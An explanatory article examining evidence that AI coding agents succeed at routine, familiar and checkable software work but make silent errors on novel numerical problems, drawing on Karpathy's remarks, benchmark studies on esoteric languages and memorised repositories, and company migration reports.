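# Where AI coding agents succeed and fail: routine integration work and novel numerical or scientific problems

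## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that can read files, run code, see the results and revise its work in a loop. Programmers now give these agents much of their everyday software work, and scientists use them to write simulations and analyse data. Many of these users report that the agents are good at some of this work and unreliable at the rest, and their reports tend to agree on which is which.

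The claim has two parts. The first is that coding agents do routine integration work well: they connect, update or migrate software by following patterns found in many public examples, such as adding a login page or moving a project to a newer version of a library. The second is that the same agents give wrong answers to novel numerical problems without warning. A numerical problem is novel here if its equations, method or combination of parts has few or no public examples. The second part asserts both that agents fail more often on these problems and that their failures do not show, and evidence for one assertion does not necessarily support the other.

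### Karpathy's version and how it changed

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, discussed coding agents with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said agents were good at boilerplate, the stock code that programs repeat with small changes, and at anything that occurs often on the internet. They had been of little use on nanochat, a repository Karpathy had just released, which covers every step of building a small ChatGPT-like system in about 8,000 lines. He said the models were "not very good at code that has never been written before".

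One failure described in the interview involved nanochat, which trains on eight graphics processors at once. Each processor computes its own gradients, the numbers that determine how the model's weights should change, and the processors have to combine these before every update. PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, has a ready-made container for this, but Karpathy had instead written a custom routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the updates. The coding models kept suggesting the container anyway. They also added unnecessary error handling and called outdated functions.

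Karpathy's October remarks describe one expert's experience on one repository, with models that are now more than a year old. He noticed these faults because he knew the code intimately and was reading what the models produced. The remarks support the idea that agents do worse on unusual code, but they don't show whether a less expert user would have noticed the faults.

Within months, Karpathy had changed his mind about much of this. In a February 2026 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he attached "a number of asterisks". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* called the change a dramatic reversal. In a talk that April at an event hosted by a venture capital firm, Karpathy said he could not remember when he had last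 corrected an agent's output, according to the transcript in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026).

Karpathy still made an exception for unusual code after reversing his view. In the same talk he described microGPT, a project to fit the training and running of a GPT model into one short Python file. He had repeatedly asked models to simplify the code further. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) gives his words as "The models hate this. They can't do it." A month after the talk Karpathy joined Anthropic (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« Je rejoins Anthropic »*), so anything he has said since comes from an employee of a company that sells a coding agent.

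In November 2026, Willison held a similar view of routine work. Asked whether the world would still need experienced engineers, he answered that the only engineering skill fading away was typing out the code, and that engineers were still responsible for deciding what to build, weighing trade-offs and making the result fast and secure. He reproduced this answer in *Lenny's Podcast* (2026). Neither man now doubts that agents can write ordinary software, so only the part of the claim about numerical work needs testing.

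### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, sets its limits and controls when it may submit its work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in OpenAI's Codex.

The agent loop begins when a user types a request. The harness builds a prompt from the request and other information, including standing instructions, a list of available tools, the folders the agent may write to, and the folder it is working in, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run a test, or a final message to the user. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times within a single request.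 When the model replies without a tool call, the loop stops and control returns to the user, who usually cares more about the files the agent changed than about the final message.

ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the typical steps an agent takes when asked to fix a bug in a login module. The agent reads several files and runs the existing tests to see which fail. It edits the code and runs the tests again. It then fixes a problem found by the linter, a program that flags suspect or untidy code. Finally, it runs the tests once more and commits the change.

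The prompt grows with every step, and a model can accept only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A modelling assumption that the user stated at the start may then remain only in condensed form.

The loop is good at correcting errors that its tools can report. If a program crashes or a test fails, the prompt then includes the error message or test failure, and the model can address it in its next reply. But if a program runs to the end and prints 0.5 when the right answer is 0.585, the prompt gains only "0.5". Nothing in the basic loop compares that number with the correct one, so the agent can finish by reporting that the work is complete.

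### Familiar tasks and checkable tasks

People who repeat the claim usually confuse a task's familiarity with its checkability. Familiarity is how closely the task resembles existing public code, and checkability is how easily someone can find out whether the result is right. The two are hard to distinguish from everyday experience because boilerplate tends to have both and research simulations often have neither, but there are real tasks with every combination.

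Karpathy told Patel that even on nanochat, agents helped rewrite the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into numbered pieces, in the programming language Rust. The task was familiar because public Rust code is plentiful. It was also easy to check because Karpathy had tests and a Python version he fully understood, whose output he could compare with the new program's.

Some tasks are familiar but hard to check. Karpathy's web app MenuGen takes a photo of a restaurant menu and shows pictures of the dishes. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment service Stripe, and thousands of websites do something similar. Karpathy recounted that the agent matched purchases to accounts by email address, so a customer who used different addresses for Google and Stripe could pay and receive nothing. Testing with a customer who used the same address for both would not reveal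 the fault. The right test is easy to write once somebody has specified that credits must attach to a permanent user ID, so the difficulty was largely that nobody had stated this requirement.

A problem can be new and still have a solution that is easy to check. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Claude later cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196*, and the checker can test either version mechanically. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, but that takes far less work than following the proof.

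The microGPT request is an example of work that is *new and hard to check*. No automatic test measures whether a program is as simple as it could be, and Karpathy suspected that the models' training had included no reward for simplicity. He could still see that the code had not become simpler. An error would be harder to spot in the first simulation of a device that couples two physical effects in a way no public code models. Before anyone has taken measurements, a wrong temperature map of that device looks much like a right one.

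Karpathy's explanation has shifted between these properties. In October 2025 he stressed how common a piece of code was on the internet. A month later, in the essay *Verifiability*, he argued that the best predictor of whether AI can automate a task is whether a model can practise it through repeated, automatically scored attempts. By April 2026 his explanation was some combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether AI companies care about it enough to train on it.

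His sense of "verifiable" applies to training, though, and a user's situation can differ. Even if a company has trained a model on thousands of numerical exercises with known answers, a scientist with a new equation will have no answer to check the output against.

If novelty causes the failures, they should become less common as models train on more examples of the unusual work. If the cause is a missing check, adding one should help even on unfamiliar problems. If the cause is an incomplete specification, as with the MenuGen payments, neither more training nor a check will help much until someone writes down the missing requirement.

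### Errors, checks and scores

A silent error is a mistake that leaves the program running and its output plausible. The MenuGen payment fault was one.

Specialists in simulation distinguish verification from validation, which ordinary speech treats as the same. Verification means checking that the code solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that those equations describe the real problem. For example, a program that correctly solves its equation for heat flow along a metal rod passes verification. It fails validation if the real rod also loses heat through its sides and the equation has no term for that loss.

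An independent check is a test whose expected answer comes from somewhere other than the code under test or the agent that wrote it. The answer may come from an exact mathematical solution, a law such as conservation of energy, a laboratory measurement or a reference implementation, which is a program whose output is trusted to be correct. Karpathy's Python tokenizer served as a reference implementation for the Rust one. An agent's tests of its own code may not be independent. If the agent has misread an equation, it can derive the expected values from the same misreading, and every test then passes even though the code is wrong.

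Benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with their own tests, commonly report Pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks has a Pass@1 of 60%. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass^3 is the chance that all three do. If each attempt at a task independently has a 60% chance of success, Pass@3 is about 94% and Pass^3 is about 22%. Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three attempts is right, and that again requires a check. Pass@1 also doesn't show how the other 40 tasks failed. Some of those programs may have crashed, and others may have printed a believable wrong number.

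### A silent error in a heated rod

A small problem shows how such an error gets past ordinary tests. A rod of length 1 has temperature 0 at its left end and temperature 1 at its right end. The temperature at position x is u(x), and the conductivity there is k(x). Heat flows from the hot end to the cold end at the rate k u', the conductivity times the slope of the temperature. In a steady state, no heat builds up inside the rod, so this rate is the same at every point, which means (k u')' = 0.

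Now let k = 1 + x, so that the material conducts twice as well at the hot end as at the cold end. Since k u' equals a constant C, u' = C/(1 + x), and integrating from the cold end gives u = C ln(1 + x). The condition u(1) = 1 gives C = 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, so u = ln(1 + x)/ln 2 and the temperature at the midpoint is 0.585.

The product rule expands (k u')' into k u'' + k' u'. If the conductivity is constant, k' is zero and the equation becomes k u'' = 0, which introductory examples often use. The mistake is to use this shorter equation for the rod with varying conductivity, where the k' u' term is still needed. Since k is never zero, the shorter equation reduces to u'' = 0, whose solution is the straight line u = x. This gives a midpoint temperature of 0.5, about 15% too low.

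| Check | Correct code | Code that solves k u'' = 0 | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs to the end | yes | yes | no |
| Temperatures at the two ends | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | no |
| Midpoint on a grid of 2 cells, 4 cells and very many | 0.5833, 0.5845, 0.5850 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | no |
| Midpoint when k is constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Heat flow k u' at the cold and hot ends | 1.443 and 1.443 | 1 and 2 | yes |

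The grid test is the most misleading of these. Engineers routinely divide a simulated object into finer cells and check that the answer stops changing. The wrong code does better on this test than the correct code, because a straight line satisfies the wrong code's equation exactly on any grid. Refining the grid measures how accurately a program solves its equation, but cannot reveal that the equation is missing a term. A test with constant k also misses the error, because the missing term is then zero and the two programs agree.

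The heat-flow check works because energy is conserved. In the wrong solution, heat enters the hot end of the rod at a rate of 2 and leaves the cold end at a rate of 1, so half of it disappears even though the rod can't lose heat anywhere else. This is impossible, and a few lines of code can detect it without the exact temperature curve.

Whether the error counts as a verification failure depends on which equation was stated beforehand. If the task specified (k u')' = 0, the code does not solve that equation, and verification should catch the error. If the agent chose the equation itself and documented it as k u'' = 0, the code matches its documentation and passes verification. The error is then in the stated equation, which validation is meant to check.

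Today's agents would probably get this rod right because textbooks cover it. In a new model with a dozen interacting terms and no exact solution, a missing term could produce the same reassuring test results. To catch the error, the user would first have to work out which quantity should stay constant.

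## Why familiar tasks should be easier, and experiments that vary familiarity

Suppose an agent writes a program for the heated rod but leaves out the varying-conductivity term. One possible reason is that programs with constant conductivity are so common in the model's training data that it wrote one despite the request. Another is that the model learned mainly from tasks that tests could score, and the available tests may not catch this mistake. Or the user may have asked for "the temperature in this rod" without mentioning that the conductivity varies, because any specialist would have known.

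These possibilities correspond to three explanations of why agents do better on familiar work: frequency, checking and specification. A single failure can involve all three, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes only how familiar a task is.

### Frequency: common code crowds out unusual code

A language model begins its training by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast collection of text that includes public code. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, worked out what mistakes this should produce. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which for code reads:

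P(code | request) ∝ P(request | code) × P(code)

The left side is the probability of a particular program given the request. P(code) is how common such a program is, regardless of the request. P(request | code) is how likely a person who wanted that program would be to write that request. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the rule compares candidate programs.

Suppose a model can write two versions of a program, and the usual version is 100 times as common as the unusual one. The user wants the unusual version and has written a request that fits it 20 times better. The odds in favour of the usual version are then 100 × 1/20, or 5 to 1, so a model that follows these odds writes the wrong program about 83% of the time. The unusual version becomes the more likely output only if the request fits it more than 100 times better.

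A perfectly explicit request should rule out the usual version of the code, however common it is, because P(request | code) for that version would be zero. McCoy and colleagues replied that a trained network rarely estimates such a probability as exactly zero, so P(code) still has some influence. They proposed only that models' errors should look as if the models multiplied these probabilities, not that models do so internally. Wrong answers should therefore tend towards common ones, which also makes them look plausible. This fits Karpathy's trouble with nanochat, where the models kept suggesting PyTorch's standard container in place of his custom routine.

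*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured how strong such defaults are when a request leaves the choice open. Eight models from 2023 and 2024 wrote code for Python tasks that called for an external library but did not name one. NumPy, a popular library for numerical arrays, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. NumPy could still have been a reasonable choice for those tasks, so the team also asked for the first code of five projects that suit Python poorly, such as a low-latency trading platform. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. Their written recommendations for these projects did not reliably predict what they then used.

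### Checking: tests shape both training and use

After learning to predict text, models train by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic scorer grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This process underlies Karpathy's argument that AI automates whatever a model can practise against a score. Tests also matter when somebody uses the agent, because the agent keeps revising its code until they pass.

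A short formula shows how much depends on the quality of the check. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and let f be the share of wrong answers that the check lets through. Assume that the check accepts every right answer. A share p of all attempts is then right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

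With p = 0.5, 100 attempts contain 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. A check with f = 0.05 lets through 2.5 wrong answers on average, so 50 of every 52.5 accepted answers are right, or 95%. A check with f = 0.6 lets through 30 wrong answers, so only 50 of 80 accepted answers are right, or 62.5%, even though the agent is equally capable in both cases.

| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | Accepted answers that are right, f = 0.05 | f = 0.6 | f = 1 (no check) |
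|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 16% | 10% |

A weak check does little harm while the agent is usually right. Someone who has used an agent for routine work, with p near 0.9, will have seen few bad results. The same check becomes harmful on a harder problem, where most of the answers it accepts may be wrong.

Retrying does not help with this. If an agent makes independent attempts until one passes, the user always gets an accepted answer, but the probability that it is right is still the one the formula gives. The formula also applies to training. If p = 0.5 and the scorer has f = 0.6, 37.5% of the attempts it rewards are wrong, and training reinforces those too.

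The value of f depends on the kind of mistake. For the rod's missing term, f = 1 for the tests of the end temperatures, the finer grid and the constant-conductivity case, and f = 0 for the heat-flow test.

### Specification: what the request leaves out

Every request relies on some shared knowledge. A person who asks for a login page does not say that the site should store passwords securely, and a physicist who asks for a simulation may not say which quantity must stay constant or where an approximation stops working. If a request omits the feature that separates two versions of a program, it fits both equally well. P(request | code) is then the same for both, and by Bayes' rule the odds stay at the full 100 to 1 in favour of the usual version. The usual login page is generally what the user wanted, so the omission does no harm. The physicist's omission is more dangerous because the simulation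 may need an unusual version.

An agent can write the same wrong program because the specification left out a requirement or because the agent has a strong tendency to write the usual version. Adding the requirement shows which was the cause. If the agent then gets the program right, the specification was incomplete, and if it still writes the usual version, the tendency was too strong.

Most experiments on familiarity compare a model's scores on common and rare versions of a task, with both versions fully described. The frequency explanation predicts a lower score on the rare version. The specification explanation predicts no difference, because both descriptions are complete. The checking explanation predicts a smaller gap when the agent can run its work and compare the result with a known answer.

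### Altered rules and rare variants, 2023–2024

The early experiments tested chat models without tools, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's agents perform. The experiments are still useful because their tasks come in closely matched pairs.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one rule in each of 11 kinds of task. For programming, they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that the first item of a list has number 1 instead of 0, and asked GPT-4 to solve standard exercises in it. On the 53 exercises where the rule affects the result, GPT-4's Pass@1 fell from 82.5% in Python to 40.5% in ThonPy. Misunderstanding the new rule may explain part of the drop, since GPT-4 answered only 78% of simple questions about it correctly, or 91% when told to reason step by step.

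A finer comparison used two-digit addition. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 100% in base 10, 82% and 63% in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, and only 23% and 38% in the rarely used bases 9 and 11. This order follows how common each base is, not how far it is from 10, since bases 9 and 11 are the closest. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not match difficulty perfectly. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, providing 16 worked examples raised its accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%.

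McCoy and colleagues found similar gaps in 2023 with pairs of tasks that need the same method. One task was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Examples with shifts of 1 and 3 are common in web text, while examples with a shift of 2 are rare. GPT-4 also sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy but into reverse order with only 32%, and alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often in a large sample of web text. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order appeared about equally often in the same sample. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

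Many of the wrong answers looked normal. In one test, GPT-4 had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which gives 490.2. It answered 457.6, which is believable but about 7% too low. Across the test, it scored 0% on this arbitrary formula and 33% on the equally simple one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to decode a message with a shift of 12, it produced a fluent English sentence about the apocalypse, unrelated to the original. Bayes' rule leads one to expect such silent errors, in which the model replaces an unlikely correct answer with likelier text.

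Training on reasoning narrowed the gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. It scored about the same on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. The difference between versions returned when the researchers made the lists harder to sort, and o1's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% when the answer was likely text to 47% when it was very unlikely text. They suggested letting models run Python code. Coding agents can now do this, and a few lines of Python can decode a shift of 2 as easily as any other shift.

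The matched pairs favour the frequency explanation, and o1's improvement suggests that practice on problems with checkable answers can weaken the effect. Neither result supports the specification explanation, because the prompts stated the unusual rule.

### Rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) repeated the comparison with much stronger models and with languages that hardly anybody uses. They wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers, checking that brackets match and finding the longest increasing subsequence. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. They then asked for the same programs in five esoteric languages, which their inventors made deliberately odd. A Brainfuck program uses eight commands to move along a tape of numbers and change them. Befunge-98 code runs in several directions across a grid. In Whitespace, only spaces,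 tabs and line breaks count. A Shakespeare program reads like a play, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions.

The models received documentation for each language but could not use tools freely. The best score in any of the five languages was 11.2%. Three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average, and no model solved any problem above the easiest of four levels. The documentation described the languages fully, so gaps in it cannot explain the drop in scores.

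It is less clear that scarcity alone caused the low scores. Python has 684,596 tagged repositories on GitHub, while Brainfuck has 2,028 and Shakespeare 11. But the rarer languages are also hard to write, even for a human expert in Python. Sharma and Chopra pointed out that models had done well on olympiad mathematics and in less common practical languages such as Rust, so difficulty or moderate rarity alone does not usually push scores this low. But their repository counts fit the scarcity explanation only loosely. Whitespace has more tagged repositories than Befunge-98, 125 against 86, yet every model scored 0% in Whitespace and several did better in Befunge-98. Sharma and Chopra acknowledged that proving a causal link would require inventing a language and varying its share of the training data while keeping its difficulty fixed.

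The second part of the claim, that errors do not show, fits some languages better than others. In Whitespace and Unlambda, most of GPT-5.4's programs were not valid code and failed before they ran, so the errors were obvious. In Brainfuck, its programs more often ran to the end and printed the wrong output. A model may need to know a language reasonably well before it can make silent errors in it. The risk may therefore be greatest in moderately unfamiliar work, where the model can produce convincing code but often misses what is different about the problem.

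Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the problems to full coding agents. They kept four of the languages and left out Unlambda, whose interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session. It could edit files and run programs without limit, and submit up to three solutions per problem. Each submission was run against six hidden tests, and the agent was shown only how many passed.

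GPT-5.4, set to its highest level of reasoning, went from almost complete failure to almost complete success:

| Language | One answer, no tools | Up to five rounds with error feedback | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

Access to an interpreter, the program that runs the code, does not explain the whole jump. The benchmark's website, EsoLang-Bench, had earlier reported that OpenAI's Codex reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck with an interpreter. In the later study, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages, but with the same tools Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7% and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 11.3%. All six agents in the study scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary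 Python repairs.

The best agents usually wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. The researchers call this metaprogramming. On one early problem, Opus 4.6 submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck and failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name the tape's cells and reuse working pieces instead of tracking every position by hand.

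When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the benefit came from working in some familiar language. Written advice to use a generator barely helped weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice, but 64 when given a small library of working helper code. Haiku 4.5 solved 7 even with the library.

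These results support both the frequency and the checking explanations. With reliable feedback, strong agents overcame most of the handicap of a rare language, as the checking explanation predicts. But they did so by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and they lost much of the gain when they couldn't do that, which fits the frequency explanation.

The result does not carry over directly to novel numerical problems, because the correct outputs of the esoteric programs were obvious. An agent that writes a sorting program in Befunge-98 can run it on a few numbers and see whether they come out in order, but there is often no similarly easy way to check the output of a new simulation.

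### Memorised repositories

Familiarity can also mean that a model has seen the exact task before. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from public Python projects. An agent receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check whether its change works. The reports and original repairs are public, so a model may have trained on the answers.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives memorisation as one of two reasons. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each reproduced the original repair or details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

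The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. That percentage does not apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, because OpenAI chose ones the model had trouble with, but at least 82 of the 500, or 16%, had such flaws. In 35.5% of the examined tasks, the tests passed only if the repair was written in one specific way. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention. For example, one description covered a single fault in a function for modular arithmetic, but the tests covered three.

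Memory could fill these gaps. In a task from Django, a popular framework for building websites, the hidden tests required a new option called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a recollection that Django had added this option around version 4.1. A complete specification would have made the recollection unnecessary, so the case supports the specification explanation, but it also shows how familiarity can hide a specification problem. An agent would have no such memory of a company's private code or a new physical model.

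Tests that reject correct answers also break the checking formula's assumption that a check accepts every right answer. If a check accepts only a share s of the right answers, the share of accepted answers that are right becomes sp/(sp + (1 − p)f). With p = 0.5 and f = 0.05, lowering s from 1 to 0.5 reduces that share only from 95% to 91%. Rejecting correct answers therefore mainly wastes a user's effort, while accepting wrong ones does the lasting damage. Wrongful rejections matter more in a benchmark because they lower the scores of agents that solved the task as described.

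Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much agents benefit from familiarity with the repositories. They disguised each SWE-bench Verified project while leaving its behaviour unchanged. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's own files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the fault in an equivalent form. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names, and the team ran the projects' tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still contained the bug.

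The full disguise lowered Pass@1 for all four models:

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the clearest signs of memorisation) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The agents still solved most of the tasks they had solved before the changes, so they were not simply reciting answers. The team tested each change separately on three models. New names lowered their scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the report lowered them by at most 2 points.

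The agents also needed more actions. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took about 100 actions per task instead of 46, and over 80% of the extra actions went into navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same fix. Unfamiliarity can therefore make a task slower and more expensive even when it does not change the result.

The new names may have hurt performance because they removed useful information, not just familiar words. A programmer can infer from `QuerySet` that the code deals with database queries, but not from `LedgerSuite`. To test whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 newer tasks that did not exist when the model came out, both with and without the disguise. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) in each condition, although it took 8% more actions with the disguise. This supports the memorisation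 account, but only weakly. On the older benchmark, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could mask. The team also ran this comparison on only one model.

Strong agents can do well on tasks whose solutions they cannot have memorised. The DeepSWE benchmark uses new tasks and tests that people wrote for real repositories, rather than repairs that had already been made. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. One task was to add a step size to list slicing in a little-known language called ABS, so that a program could, for example, pick out every second item. No earlier solution existed in that repository, but Python has had the same feature for decades. The frequency explanation therefore predicts success on this new task, because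 the pattern was familiar.

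## Routine software work: repository benchmarks, migrations and merged changes

Companies have tried agents on familiar work, especially migrations, at a far larger scale than adding a step size to ABS in one repository. A migration moves software to a newer library, language version or data format while keeping its behaviour the same.

### Replacing a date library

Many Java programs once used a library called Joda-Time to handle dates. In 2014 Java added a similar built-in package, java.time, and companies with old code have been switching to it since. If a company has 400 files that use Joda-Time, an agent can find most of them with a text search, because a file normally names the libraries it uses near the top. The agent then rewrites the Joda-Time calls in each file.

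A typical edit replaces Joda-Time's `getMillis()`, which converts a point in time into a count of milliseconds, with java.time's `toInstant().toEpochMilli()`. If the agent switches a date to java.time but leaves this call unchanged, the compiler, which translates the code into runnable form, reports a missing method and gives the file and line. It also reports an error wherever another file still passes in a Joda-Time date. The agent fixes those lines and compiles again. Once the code compiles, the agent runs the project's tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and merge into the main code or close.

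The frequency, checking and specification explanations all predict that agents will do well here. Many programmers have made this migration in public code, the compiler and tests catch most mistakes, and the old code already defines what the new code should do. Success at migrations therefore supports the claim that agents do well at routine work, but it doesn't show which of these advantages matters most.

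A migration from Joda-Time to java.time can still introduce silent errors. In Joda-Time, `Days.daysBetween(start, end).getDays()` counts the days between two dates. A plausible replacement, `Period.between(start, end).getDays()`, compiles but returns only the days left over after whole years and months. The period from 1 January to 5 March 2026 is two months and four days, so the old code returns 63 and the new code returns 4. A test with dates a week apart would not reveal the error because both versions return 7.

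However, the old program provides an independent check. An engineer or the agent can run both versions on a thousand random pairs of dates and compare the results.

### Migrations at Google and Spotify

The most detailed company figures come from Google. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. Software located the places that needed changing, and a language model helped to change them. The developers submitted 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits. The model generated 74.45% of the changes and 69.46% of the edits, and people wrote the remaining edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations.

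Another Google paper, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), explains how the company makes such estimates. Google defined success as saving at least 50% of the time for the whole job, which includes finding the code to change, reviewing the edits and rolling them out. For finished migrations, engineers estimated the time saved mostly from historical data. For some unfinished ones, including a migration away from Joda-Time, experts estimated the time saved on a set of changes and extrapolated to the rest.

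Halving the total time is a demanding target because it covers the whole job, not just writing the code. If writing the edits used to take half of that time, a model would have to write them instantly and add no review work to reach 50%. The baseline is less certain, because it comes from past projects or experts' estimates of how long the work would otherwise have taken. People at Google also reviewed the generated code like any other code and added missing tests, so the results describe a model working with experienced reviewers.

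Spotify has gone further in letting an agent work alone. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a tool that edits code, runs builds and tests, and opens pull requests automatically. Teams had merged more than 1,500 of the tool's pull requests by November 2025, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). By March 2026 they were merging 1,000 every ten days, according to two Spotify engineers whose conference talk is covered in InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026).

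Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that a recent Java migration across the company's backend services took three days, whereas earlier migrations occupied hundreds of teams for weeks or months. The agent accounts for only part of the speedup, because Spotify added it to Fleet Management, an existing system for making changes across many repositories.

Spotify used a coding agent to help move thousands of programs to new versions of the datasets they read. The fourth part of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* estimates that this saved 10 engineering weeks. ZenML's summary of the project, *Background Coding Agents for Large-Scale Dataset Migrations* (2026), instead gives 10 weeks as the estimated time the work would have taken by hand. If ZenML's figure is right, the agent saved less than 10 weeks, because engineers also spent time preparing the migration and reviewing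 the agent's 240 pull requests.

The agent did well on programs written in two standardised frameworks, BigQuery Runner and dbt, and had more trouble with Scio, where programs vary more. This fits the frequency explanation but doesn't rule out the checking explanation, because less standardised programs may also be harder to test.

These reports have a strong selection effect, because companies have good reason to publish migrations that went well and little reason to publish ones they abandoned. Firms that sell the models have an even stronger motive to publicize successes. Anthropic's *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK* advertises savings of "up to 90%", which is the best result, not the average. The company reports show that agents can carry out large migrations, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

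A fixed set of tasks gives a success rate because it also counts failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 63.9% of the company's internal database migration tasks, compared with 42.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks may be harder than replacing a date library, but the results show that not all migrations are easy for agents.

### How often maintainers merge agents' changes

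Public repositories provide a less selective record, because GitHub keeps rejected pull requests as well as merged ones. The AIDev dataset collects many pull requests written by Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Its first version dates from 2025, so much of the evidence concerns older models.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at GitHub repositories with at least 500 stars (user bookmarks). Maintainers had merged 6,774 of the 11,048 closed agent pull requests in these repositories, or 61%.

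The merge rate depends on the type of task. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), maintainers merged 84.0% of chores (a label often used for dependency updates and similar upkeep), 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found a similar order, with higher merge rates for documentation, build settings and automated test set-ups than for changes to what the software does.

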